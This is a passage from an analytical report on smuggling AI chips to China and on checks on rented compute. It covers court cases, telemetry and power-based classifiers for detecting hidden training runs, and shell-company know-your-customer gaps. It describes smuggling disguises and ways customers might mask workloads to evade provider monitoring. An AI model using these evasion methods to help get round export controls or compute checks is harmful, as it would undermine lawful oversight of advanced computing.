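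The group was careless. According to the indictment, Zheng told the others in a group chat not to mention China and to delete a line about Chinese customers, but he was on the emails himself, so the sellers could still see the link to China. English wrote that he wanted a written assurance that nothing illegal was going on. A better-prepared group would have had a real Thai company answer the emails, as the buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly did with its own executives and a rented warehouse. The case is good evidence that a seller can catch a buyer with no credible end user, but it doesn't show much about whether a seller can catch a buyer who has created one.

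An anonymous informant also emailed BIS in early 2024 with screenshots of the group's messages. The FBI did not arrest anyone until March 2026, the month after border officers found the group chat on Kelly's phone at Newark airport. The account above comes from prosecutors, who have charged all three men with conspiring to smuggle and to break export controls. Article 12 would have required a chemical trader who received such an order to report it to the authorities. In this case, the known report came from an informant, and the same buyer returned within three months.

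### Megaspeed and the empty racks

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing, is the largest of the four matters and the least settled. Evertiq cites earlier reporting that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips over the past two years. Officials in several countries are trying to find out whether some of those chips ended up in China. Renting computing to Chinese clients from Southeast Asia did not generally require a licence before November 2026, so the company had a lawful way to serve them without moving any hardware to China.

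At the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary earlier in 2026. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, and no chips, according to a senior official quoted in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The official, who spoke anonymously, said that Megaspeed had probably sent most of its Nvidia hardware to Indonesia and that investigators believed much of it had gone on to China, possibly by private jet. The police would not comment. Transshipment would explain the empty racks, but so would a delayed installation or a decision to put the chips somewhere else.

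Malaysia's trade ministry and customs are checking whether Megaspeed's local unit, Speedmatrix, re-exported any chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026). Malaysian police have been investigating wider American allegations since April 2025. They want to know whether smugglers used the country as a transit hub or worked through local proxy companies (The Straits Times, *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025*, 2026). The home minister would not say whether police had found any evidence (Malaysiakini, *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*, 2026).

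Singapore's police and customs began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. They suspect false declarations in the purchase of servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia, and want to know whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. A year later the police concluded that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's chief executive at the time had committed any offence, but that she had knowingly played down her role in the company. They warned her and barred her from returning to Singapore. If she misled the police about how much of the company she controlled, a supplier probably wouldn't have learned the truth from a questionnaire.

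The Commerce Department had opened its own inquiry in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, though the two departments say only that criminal conduct "may have occurred". In late November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and its affiliates on the Entity List, which bars them from buying AI chips without a US licence. Singapore's prime minister said the next day that his country's investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Megaspeed says it takes its export-control duties "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to make a full inventory of its chips. That inventory could answer the main question if someone independent checks it against the machines.

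| Case | Alleged or admitted disguise | Check it met | What exposed it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | False end user, transshipment, unmarked boxes, replicas | Compliance holds, company audit, Commerce inspection | Cameras and messages provided evidence; the first lead is unclear | Sun guilty; Liaw pleads not guilty; Chang at large |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Shell company, false end users, invented brand, misdescribed cargo | Seller's questions, export controls at the border | Seizure in Atlanta, then a tip and an undercover agent | Hsu and Hao Global guilty; Gong and Yuan plead not guilty |
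| Thai orders | False end user | Checks by the server maker and chip maker | No verifiable buyer; anonymous tip | Charges against three men |
| Megaspeed | Suspected transshipment | Police search, customs inquiries | Unresolved | US criminal investigation; on the Entity List |

### Variations on the same methods

Other prosecutions involve the same methods with small changes. In October 2026 the FBI arrested Greg Lui, who owned a computer company near Los Angeles, for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) alleges false paperwork and shipments through third countries. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) adds that the servers went through Malaysia and Singapore, and that Lui's company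 received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months. Shipping companies don't normally pay for the servers they move, so these payments were suspicious. Payments also pointed to Unimed's real supplier well before anyone traced them.

In Florida, prosecutors allege that a front company called Janford Realtor bought chips for China. EconoTimes reports that the company had never completed a property deal. A basic KYC question about what the customer does should have stopped the estate agency, so either nobody asked or the answer didn't prevent the sale. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips entered China.

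### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The sums in these cases can't be added together, because that would mix successful attempts with failed ones. The $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case is the value of purchases, the $160 million in Gatekeeper includes attempted exports that agents stopped, and the seller never shipped the $170 million Thai order.

The best-known overall estimate of AI chip smuggling into China comes from a 2025 paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because such an estimate has to rely on indirect evidence, such as press reports.

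The Super Micro indictment allows a rough check of the lowest estimate. The 232 servers in the Thai order cost $61.8 million, or about $266,000 each. At that price, $510 million buys about 1,900 servers, which would hold some 15,000 chips, or fewer if many were newer, more expensive models. If the allegation is true, one network moved roughly as many chips in a few weeks of 2025 as the lowest estimate gives for all smuggling in 2024. This doesn't refute the estimate, because the years differ, but it makes the estimate look less reliable as a guide to later smuggling.

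How much the smuggled chips matter depends on what the buyers want to do with them. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal for checks on compute providers, told The Wire China that schemes like Gatekeeper probably could not supply the clusters of 100,000 chips or more that frontier developers need. He thought research institutes or military users might run simulations on smaller clusters. Gatekeeper's 7,000 chips would still have an aggregate TPP of about 110 million, nine times the threshold in the remote-access rule of November 2026. Running for 90 days at 40 per cent of full speed, they would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission.

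A single large developer may also combine many small lots of chips. The Wire China cites a Reuters report in which an unnamed US official said that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, may have trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it could not lawfully buy. One anonymous official is weak evidence for such an important claim.

### Can the industry police itself?

Nvidia has cited the Thai case as proof that its system works. "Despite several efforts, the would-be smugglers failed to clear our diligence process", a spokesperson told CRN. The company also argues that smuggling is a poor way to build a data centre, because data centres are large and complicated systems and Nvidia provides no support or repairs for restricted products. It still plans to appoint a compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board, according to EconoTimes.

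*Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, draws the opposite conclusion from the record. It notes that Nvidia once dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales", and calls the Super Micro case a clear failure of self-policing. It recommends stricter diligence laws, more money for BIS, and limits on Chinese firms' access to American chips wherever those firms are. It argues that a Chinese firm operating in the United States can currently buy advanced chips freely and breaks the law only if it exports them.

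Nvidia is right about the Thai orders, where its own staff's suspicions helped stop a valuable sale. But Nvidia saw the customer in that case. In Gatekeeper, Lenovo dealt with Hsu, so Nvidia's diligence had nothing to examine. Grunewald argues in The Wire China that the chip maker isn't really to blame if a server builder is careless, and that the question is what Lenovo should have done. Nvidia's "no sell" decision on Megaspeed came at least five months after Commerce had opened an investigation, and a month after Commerce had asked for the sales records. The decision therefore looks more like a response to the government than a discovery by the company, though Nvidia may already have had doubts.

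The Super Micro case does not quite fit the critics' account either. The company's compliance staff put shipments on hold and sent auditors across the Pacific. If the indictment is accurate, senior people who wanted to protect sales undermined the staff, and the auditors had no good way to check the servers. A legal duty to do more diligence would have led to another visit to the same warehouse, but the company needed compliance staff whom a co-founder could not overrule and a better way to inspect servers. A new duty would have helped more in the Gatekeeper case, if it had made Lenovo look into Hao Global's finances before treating it as an ordinary American customer.

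Private checks also provided very little of the evidence behind these prosecutions. Outside informants helped expose the New Jersey warehouse and the Thai orders. Grunewald said the Gatekeeper informant had acted "out of the goodness of their heart", and he supports a bill in Congress that would reward people who report export violations. BIS has lost many staff since the start of 2025. Heim thinks governments should ask companies for more diligence but expect some smuggling to continue, because stopping all of it would cost too much. Precursor regulators reached a similar position decades ago.

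### Why chips are easier to follow than chemicals

Unlike drums of acetone, which are interchangeable, every chip and server has its own serial number. A seller can therefore record which machines went to which customer, and an inspector who finds one in the wrong place can trace it back to a sale. To prevent this, the smugglers covered up Nvidia's barcodes in New York and, allegedly, moved stickers in Southeast Asia. Because stickers can be covered or moved, serial numbers will be much more useful to inspectors who read them electronically from a running machine.

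The supply of AI chips is also far more concentrated than the supply of drug precursors. Traffickers who lost one source of ephedrine could turn to manufacturers in several countries, and later to chemicals that no treaty listed. Nvidia is the only designer of its chips, so it can cut a buyer off from official sales worldwide. But there are many more distributors and server makers below Nvidia, and most of these schemes began at that level. Concentration therefore helps prevent diversion only if these companies tell Nvidia who their customers are.

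A drug maker uses up a precursor such as pseudoephedrine in one batch, but a smuggled chip adds to a stock that lasts for years, so each missed shipment of chips matters more. On the other hand, chips lose strategic value as better ones appear. Since January 2026 US policy has allowed exporters to apply for licences to sell H200s to China, and many of the Gatekeeper chips were H200s. A control that had only delayed their arrival by a year would already have achieved most of its purpose.

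The chips use a lot of electricity. An eight-chip server of the H100 generation can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the 2,107 servers that Super Micro's auditors counted would have needed about 21 megawatts, before cooling. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reports that Speedmatrix leased 18 megawatts of capacity from one data-centre operator. A genuine buyer of 2,107 servers would have a contract for that much power, or at least a plan to get one. At the price of the Thai order, the servers in that warehouse should have been worth more than half a billion dollars, yet they were in storage, earning nothing. Asking to see the power contract would have been easier than counting servers, and the check would have been harder to pass with replicas.

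The chips' need for power and maintenance is less useful to enforcers at the real destination. A data centre in Shenzhen is conspicuous, but American inspectors can't walk in, and the local authorities have little reason to enforce a foreign export control. Nvidia's refusal to repair restricted chips makes them more expensive to run but doesn't prevent their use.

Inspectors can learn much more at the false destination when the goods are chips, because chips are not used up. An honest cosmetics company would be expected to have no acetone left a year after buying some, so an official learns nothing by visiting. A company that bought several thousand chips a year ago should still have them, in racks and switched on. If they are missing, that needs explaining, which is why the empty racks in Indonesia matter even though nobody has shown where the chips went.

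## What can a cloud provider see and stop that a chemical supplier cannot?

A cloud provider knows where its chips are because it keeps them in its own data centre and sells only the use of them. It can notice misuse more easily than a chemical supplier can, and it can stop the misuse after the sale. But rented computing doesn't pass through customs, the provider has usually promised not to read its customers' data, and it can't take back a model that a customer has already copied.

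### What the provider keeps

A chemical supplier loses control of a drum on delivery. If it learns a week later that the buyer was a front company, it can refuse the next order and call the police, but it can't take the drum back. A cloud provider that learns the same about a customer still controls every machine the customer is using.

A cloud provider keeps its chips, which rules out several of the disguises that smugglers use. Smugglers can't send a server through a third country under a false name if it never leaves the provider's racks, and replicas wouldn't fool the provider, because it runs the real machines. A customer can still get access with a false identity, because the provider knows where its chips are but not necessarily who is using them.

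The provider also meters use, whereas a supplier knows how much acetone it sold but not how much the customer has used or when. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls the conversion of chip-hours into operations "compute accounting". The total number of operations sets an upper limit on any single job, even if the provider has no idea what the customer is doing. For example, a thousand H200s running at full 8-bit speed for 30 days can perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the level at which a developer must notify the European Commission. The provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that the customer has not done a notifiable training run using only those chips.

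A chemical supplier may get only one chance to question an order, but a cloud provider bills its customer repeatedly and can compare each month's use with what the customer said it would do. Heim and colleagues thought customers would find it very hard or impossible to alter these billing records, though they could falsify much of what they say about themselves.

The biggest difference in remedies is that a cloud provider can still cut off a doubtful customer after letting it start. Heim and colleagues rated cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and noted that providers already do it widely. A provider can also reduce a customer's capacity or pause a job while it asks questions. Mexican customs could not get Unimed's drums back so easily after releasing them from Manzanillo.

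The remedy also works on arrangements made before a rule, whereas a new rule could hardly stop the use of ephedrine that a factory has already consumed. The US rule of November 2026, for example, requires data centres that already serve covered Chinese customers to get a licence to continue.

Large rentals can also end quickly for other reasons. ServerNews' *Oracle отказалась от облачной ИИ-сделки с Tencent, лишившись многомиллиардного контракта* (2026) reports that Oracle, an American cloud company, ended a $7 billion deal with the Chinese company Tencent within weeks of signing it. Tencent was to rent 100,000 advanced chips in Oracle's data centres in Southeast Asia. Oracle had no hardware to recover, because the chips would have stayed under its control throughout the rental.

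### Microsoft and Unit 8200

One well-documented case of a provider cutting off a powerful customer involved surveillance rather than AI training. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported allegations that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of Palestinian civilians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

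Microsoft investigated without opening the customer's files. Smith wrote that it used its own business records, including financial statements and internal messages. These contained evidence of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* adds that an outside law firm carried out the second review and the ministry had a chance to show it was following the terms. A chemical supplier would have no comparable records of what a customer did after delivery.

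However, the records only confirmed a suspicion that somebody else had raised. The Guardian traced the project to a 2021 meeting between Microsoft's chief executive and the unit's commander, so Microsoft may have been billing for the storage for years. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft has since begun to change how it reviews national-security contracts before signing them, and has given employees a new way to report concerns anonymously.

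The cut-off came fifty days after the article, and by then the recordings had apparently been moved. According to sources in a Guardian report, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, Unit 8200 moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication. The sources said it held as much as 8,000 terabytes and that the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper. Microsoft could block the unit from using its machines, but this did not prevent the unit from taking its data elsewhere.

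### A finished model can leave

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, and is much smaller than that archive. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. A 10-gigabit connection could carry it out of the data centre in under half an hour. The customer could then copy it any number of times and run it elsewhere, on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

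A drug maker needs more precursor for each batch, so a supplier can still limit production by refusing the next order. A developer with a finished model may not need to order more computing, so the provider has to act while the training run is under way. Developers save copies of a model as a run proceeds, so a customer who is cut off may still be able to continue from one of them on another provider's chips.

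US rules briefly treated a model as something a company could export. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* of January 2025 advised cloud providers to ask whether a customer intended to export its trained model, which might require a licence. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the rule also described warning signs for American providers that train an advanced model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster notes, and did not replace that control.

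### No border, no cargo

Several parties handle or review a precursor shipment and might object to it, including customs officers and the authorities of two countries. Even Amarvel, which willingly supplied fentanyl makers, had to get its parcels past customs. When a developer in Shenzhen uses a cluster in Osaka, nothing goes through customs, and no exporting authority notifies an importing one. The provider may be the only party able to notice a problem, so a complicit or careless provider is probably more dangerous than a complicit chemical company.

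When a customer rents computing, police also have no shipment to seize. Intercepting a drum of chemicals gives them evidence for a trial and keeps the chemicals out of a laboratory. A provider that closes an account has only its records, but these may be better evidence than shipping papers because they show when the customer used the chips and how it paid.

Customers also have strong claims to confidentiality. A cosmetics company has little reason to object if a customs officer tests its acetone, but a cloud customer may have trade secrets, its clients' personal data and a very expensive model on the provider's machines. Heim and colleagues found that cloud services are typically designed so that providers cannot inspect or keep a customer's code and data. They concluded that a provider could not check details such as the type of training data without looking at the code or data. They hoped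 that "confidential computing", in which protected hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest, might eventually change this.

They also argued that privacy law is less of an obstacle than it seems, because rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals, and the customers of interest are a few large companies. They may be right about the law, but providers also have a commercial reason to protect customers' privacy, since customers won't store secrets with a company they don't trust. A workable check therefore probably has to use signals that reveal little about the content of a job.

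### What the signals show

Cloud providers already collect many of those signals. In 2024 Heim and colleagues reviewed providers' privacy policies and interviewed six commercial providers. They found that providers collected chip counts and hours of use for billing, and power use and network traffic for maintenance. Some also recorded how busy each chip was.

The number of chips a customer requests is the simplest signal. A customer that asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network is much more likely than most to be planning a large training run, but it could also use them to train many small models or run a finished model for the public.

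Network traffic helps distinguish training a model from serving it to users. Chips training a model together exchange results in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet during the run. Chips serving a finished model to the public must receive requests from the internet and send back answers.

Power use can also help a provider recognise training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that during large training runs, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, so their power draw rises and falls about once a second. Training also takes more computation than inference, the ordinary use of a finished model, which only involves making predictions. In training, the chips make a prediction and then work backwards to calculate how each weight should change. This second step takes about twice as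 much computation as the prediction.

Providers may know less than this list suggests. *Workload Intelligence* (2025), by Fonseca, Zhu, Bianchini and colleagues, describes cloud workloads as "largely opaque to the cloud platform". According to the paper, the platform typically learns little more than which type of virtual machine (a software-defined share of a computer) the customer chose. The list and the paper can both be right if providers collect readings to keep their hardware running but seldom use them to work out what each customer is doing. Providers also have more reason to watch large AI clusters, which are unusual.

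### Testing the label

A provider can ask a customer to declare what it will run, such as inference for a chatbot. The customer can falsify this workload declaration as easily as a cargo label. Heim and colleagues suggested a way to check it. The provider would first list the clusters it offers that are large enough to train a frontier model. Before renting one out, it would verify the customer's identity and ask for a declaration. It would then use software to classify the job from its technical readings, and investigate if the result was unclear or didn't match the declaration.

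The classifier plays the same role as the laboratory at Manzanillo. It can repeat its test every few seconds for as long as the job runs, whereas customs officers usually sample a drum once. But it gives only a probability, while a laboratory can identify a chemical almost beyond doubt.

In 2024 the evidence for such classifiers was modest. Heim and colleagues cited research that distinguished AI jobs across ten types of model with 95 per cent accuracy, but they doubted that a commercial provider would do as well, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

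Newer experiments have produced better results. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They ran about 160 different jobs on nine models of chip, and their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. When they built it using data from only eight of the models, it was at least 99 per cent accurate on the ninth, whichever model they left out. This is useful because providers keep buying new hardware. However, their largest machines had eight chips, and frontier training runs use tens of thousands.

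Such readings help only if they are genuine. A provider checking a customer can usually trust them, because in an ordinary cloud service the customer doesn't control the software that collects them. A regulator checking the provider has less reason to trust them. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) therefore used an external probe to measure the current flowing to an H200 chip. Five-second recordings were enough to tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models that had not been used to build the classifier. The study tested only one chip and models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, which are small by today's standards. An inspector would also need physical access, probably all the time.

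External probes raise their own privacy problem. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and weights. A detailed enough measurement may expose some of the secrets the provider has promised not to look at.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to testing a cargo label. Kimpson recorded the current that one H200 chip drew during declared work and then flagged anything that looked different, so the method needed no examples of forbidden work. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, separate monitors on a thousand chips would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day, though one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate. Kimpson used a small model,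 and if the reference recording were corrupted, the monitor could miss training without giving any sign that something was wrong.

Customers might also disguise their workloads, which made training harder to detect in some of these experiments, though it usually slowed the work or required extra computing.

Even a small error rate matters when most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers who say they are not training, and ten of them are lying. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates applied to whole customers, the provider would catch about ten liars and wrongly flag about thirty honest customers. The provider should therefore treat a flag as a reason to ask questions, and would need more evidence before cutting anyone off.

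*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. It adds that the distinction may matter less, because developers can increasingly improve a model's performance by adapting it after the main training run or by using more computing when it answers.

None of these classifiers can show what a model is for, so a provider can't use them to confirm that a customer qualifies for the US exemption for recommender systems.

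### Cloud services, bare machines and whole buildings

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider runs the underlying software and the customer works inside a virtual machine. The provider can take readings from each chip, measure network traffic and close the account without touching the hardware.

A customer that rents bare machines installs and controls nearly all of the software on them, so the provider may not receive readings from inside the machines, or may be unable to trust the ones it gets. The provider still knows how many machines the customer has and for how long, can usually measure their power use and network traffic from outside, and can disconnect the customer.

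A company that leases out a whole data centre may supply only the building, electricity and cooling, while the tenant brings its own chips. A company in the position of Speedmatrix's landlord can estimate how many chips the tenant could power, but may not know who is using them. It can end the lease or switch off the electricity, but a tenant that owns its chips can move them to another building.

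The electricity meter may still help a provider detect training runs. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from the power use of a whole data centre, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Their method detects the regular rhythm of training, so other equipment with a similar rhythm can also set it off. They assumed the main job accounted for about 90 per cent of the AI equipment's peak power, which fits a building with one large tenant better than one shared by hundreds of customers. They have not yet tested the method on a real data centre.

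Microsoft could measure the Israeli defence ministry's use of its Azure cloud. But Microsoft (2025) explained that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. A software company knows about as much about such use as a chemical supplier knows about what happens to its product after delivery.

Some of the largest AI developers own their data centres, so the provider and the customer are the same company. Heim and colleagues wanted the rules to cover this internal use too, so that a company couldn't escape them by not calling itself a customer. Even under such rules, the company would be checking itself, though it would have excellent records.

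The table compares what sellers can do if they become suspicious after making a sale in good faith. The last column describes an ordinary cloud service.

| | Chemicals | AI chips | Rented compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the goods | The customer | The customer | The provider |
| What the seller can measure | Later orders only | Later orders; serial numbers if someone inspects the chips | Chip-hours, power and network traffic |
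| Checks at a border | Permits, notifications and customs inspection | Export licences and customs inspection | None on the customer's use |
| How to test a false label | Laboratory sample | Switch on the machine and read its serial number electronically | Compare the declared workload with technical readings |
| Main limit on that test | Someone must hold the goods until the result arrives | Inspectors need access to the machines | Errors, disguised workloads and customer confidentiality |
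| Remedy after the sale | Refuse the next order; police may seize what remains | Refuse further sales and support; authorities may seize the chips | Reduce, pause or end access |
| What the customer can keep | Unused chemicals and any drug already made | Working chips, for years | Copies of the data and of any trained model |

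## Can resellers, foreign subsidiaries and shell companies hide who is renting?

A cloud provider can measure a customer's use and cut it off, but that doesn't help against a barred developer if the provider thinks it is dealing with somebody else. A reseller, a foreign subsidiary or a shell company can put a different name on the contract. That company may be real, have signed the contract itself and pay its bills, and an ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) check mostly confirms those facts. To learn who is using the chips, a provider usually needs other evidence, such as where the money comes from and who logs in.

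### Leases that needed no disguise

Until November 2026 most Chinese developers had no need to hide when they rented chips abroad. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) advised against a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would push customers towards less regulated countries. They preferred to bar particular companies, such as those on the Entity List.

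Some of this business was done openly. Tencent itself was the customer in the deal that Oracle abandoned, and Megaspeed could have served Chinese clients just as openly. Before 19 November 2026, such leases were generally lawful, with or without an intermediary, if the chips had reached the data centre legally and the provider did not know of a military or weapons use. BIS may take a stricter view of some older leases, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about them contestable.

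Drug traffickers have disguised their orders for decades because precursor controls gave them a reason to lie. Most Chinese companies renting compute have had a similar reason for little more than two weeks. Nobody yet has good evidence of how often a disguise would get past a provider, and the lack of known cases doesn't show that providers would catch one.

### A reseller in the broker's place

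The ephedrine brokers of the 1990s gave manufacturers their own names, which were accurate but did not identify the final buyers. A reseller of computing can do the same. Suppose a provider rents 5,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. An ordinary check would catch a reseller that did not exist or whose owners were on a sanctions list. It would not identify the reseller's own customers unless the provider asked about them, and even an honest reseller has a good commercial reason not to answer, because a provider that knows the customers can approach them directly.

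The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have extended cloud providers' customer checks to their foreign resellers. But Allison and Triolo (2024) pointed out in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that nobody yet knew how companies would verify some of the information they would have to collect.

A reseller is in one respect easier to supervise than a chemical broker, because it stays involved for as long as anyone uses the chips, while the broker's role ends once the chemicals are delivered. The provider can often tell whether 5,000 chips rented to a reseller are serving hundreds of small customers or running one enormous job. If it is one job, the provider can demand the customer's name and contract before letting the job continue. Comparing the customer's payments to the reseller with records of who logs in and from where would usually show whether the named customer is the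 one using the chips. A complicit reseller could forge a contract, but it would find it harder to also forge a payment history and months of login records that match.

### Subsidiaries and third countries

Sending ephedrine through a third country meant moving the drums twice, but renting compute through one changes only the customer's address while the chips stay where they are. A developer in Shanghai might rent a cluster in Malaysia through a company in Singapore, so that the provider sees an ordinary regional customer. Heim and Egan thought providers could restrict access by country, but only if they sufficiently checked who the end user was.

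If the Singapore company is a declared subsidiary, the check is easy, and under the November rule its Chinese parent makes it a covered customer. Company registers and published accounts will expose many subsidiaries that do not declare a parent. A company that the developer controls without owning is harder to detect. It might depend on the developer for loans, staff or all of its revenue, while its shares belong to a private investor with no obvious connection to the developer. An ordinary ownership check would find only the investor.

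A provider could learn more by checking the customer's audited accounts, where the money for the first payment came from, and who employs the engineers who will run the cluster. None of these is conclusive alone, because an honest Singapore company may well borrow from a Chinese bank or employ engineers in Shanghai. They become persuasive when all three point to the same developer. The best evidence is where the finished model goes, but the provider would learn that too late for it to be of much use.

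### Shell companies and the experiment of 2010–2011

A shell company has no real business. Most are lawful, and many hold assets, but a barred customer can use one as a front. A provider's ordinary check would catch an invented company, as a search of the Hong Kong register would have caught Unimed's fictitious supplier. It would probably also catch a shell with no staff or money that wanted a large cluster. But the provider would accept a genuine certificate of incorporation, and whether it could trace the company to a person from that certificate depends on the firm that set the company up.

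*Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, is the best direct test of formation agents, the firms that set up companies for a fee. They invented 21 consultants who wanted to form a company and keep the matter confidential, and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. (Later accounts by the same team give slightly different totals.) Each email asked what identity documents the agent would need. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the world's standards against money laundering, requires that authorities be able to find a company's real owner. In practice, they can do so only if the agent has collected proof of identity.

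The researchers randomly chose which agent got which email, so they could attribute differences in the replies to the wording. A control version came from a consultant in a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. In the corruption version, the consultant lived in a country such as Uzbekistan or Guinea and worked in government procurement. In the terrorism version he was, for example, a Lebanese citizen in Saudi Arabia who worked for Muslim charities. In other versions he offered extra money for confidentiality, or mentioned the FATF's rules and the penalties for breaking them.

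The table gives the results outside the separate US sample, as percentages of all enquiries.

| Version of the email | No identity document required | Uncertified document | Certified document | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk consultant | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
| Corruption risk | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
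| Offer to pay extra | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |
| Mention of penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |

Across both samples, 22 per cent of the agents' replies asked for no identification, and about another 26 per cent asked for a document but did not require a certified copy. The obvious corruption risk hardly changed agents' willingness to sell an anonymous company. The terrorism email made such offers rarer, mainly because fewer agents answered it.

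The researchers concluded that customers could bribe a significant share of agents to ignore the rules, but their figures only partly support this. Offering extra money reduced demands for certified documents from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. But it did not increase offers of a fully anonymous company, which fell from 8.7 to 6.0 per cent, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

Many agents never replied, and some may have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To check, the researchers sent the silent agents a harmless message asking whether they were still in business. More than 90 per cent ignored that too, so caution did not explain most of the silence.

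### Rich countries, poor countries and tax havens

Findley and colleagues compared countries using a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of agents a customer must approach to be offered a company without being asked for identification. It is 1 divided by the share of enquiries that produce such an offer, so a higher count means a stricter country. The count was 7.8 in rich countries, 12 in developing countries and 25.2 in tax havens. Agents in Jersey, the Cayman Islands and the Bahamas never offered an anonymous company.

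In the United States, 41.5 per cent of the agents who replied asked for no identification, compared with 16.5 per cent in the international sample. Only ten of the 1,722 agents in the US sample asked for certified documents. Delaware, Wyoming and Nevada, whose agents are especially likely to sell companies to foreigners, were among the worst states.

The tax-haven result is firmer than the contrast between rich and poor countries. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* summarises the journal version (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) more cautiously, stating that agents in poor nations "sometimes" complied better. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) analysed 2,161 enquiries to 1,639 agents and again found rich countries less compliant than either tax havens or poor countries.

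Supervision explains the pattern better than wealth does. Poor countries did at least as well as rich ones, and Zimmerman notes in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, a brief on the experiment, that agents complied most where governments regulated and audited them, whereas the United States did not even license them. Laws alone were a poor guide to compliance. Allred and colleagues found that the FATF's official grades for each country's rules on beneficial owners explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in agents' behaviour. A compute provider that treats a customer as low-risk because it comes from a respectable country would be relying on much the same sort of grade.

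### The repeat, and the banks

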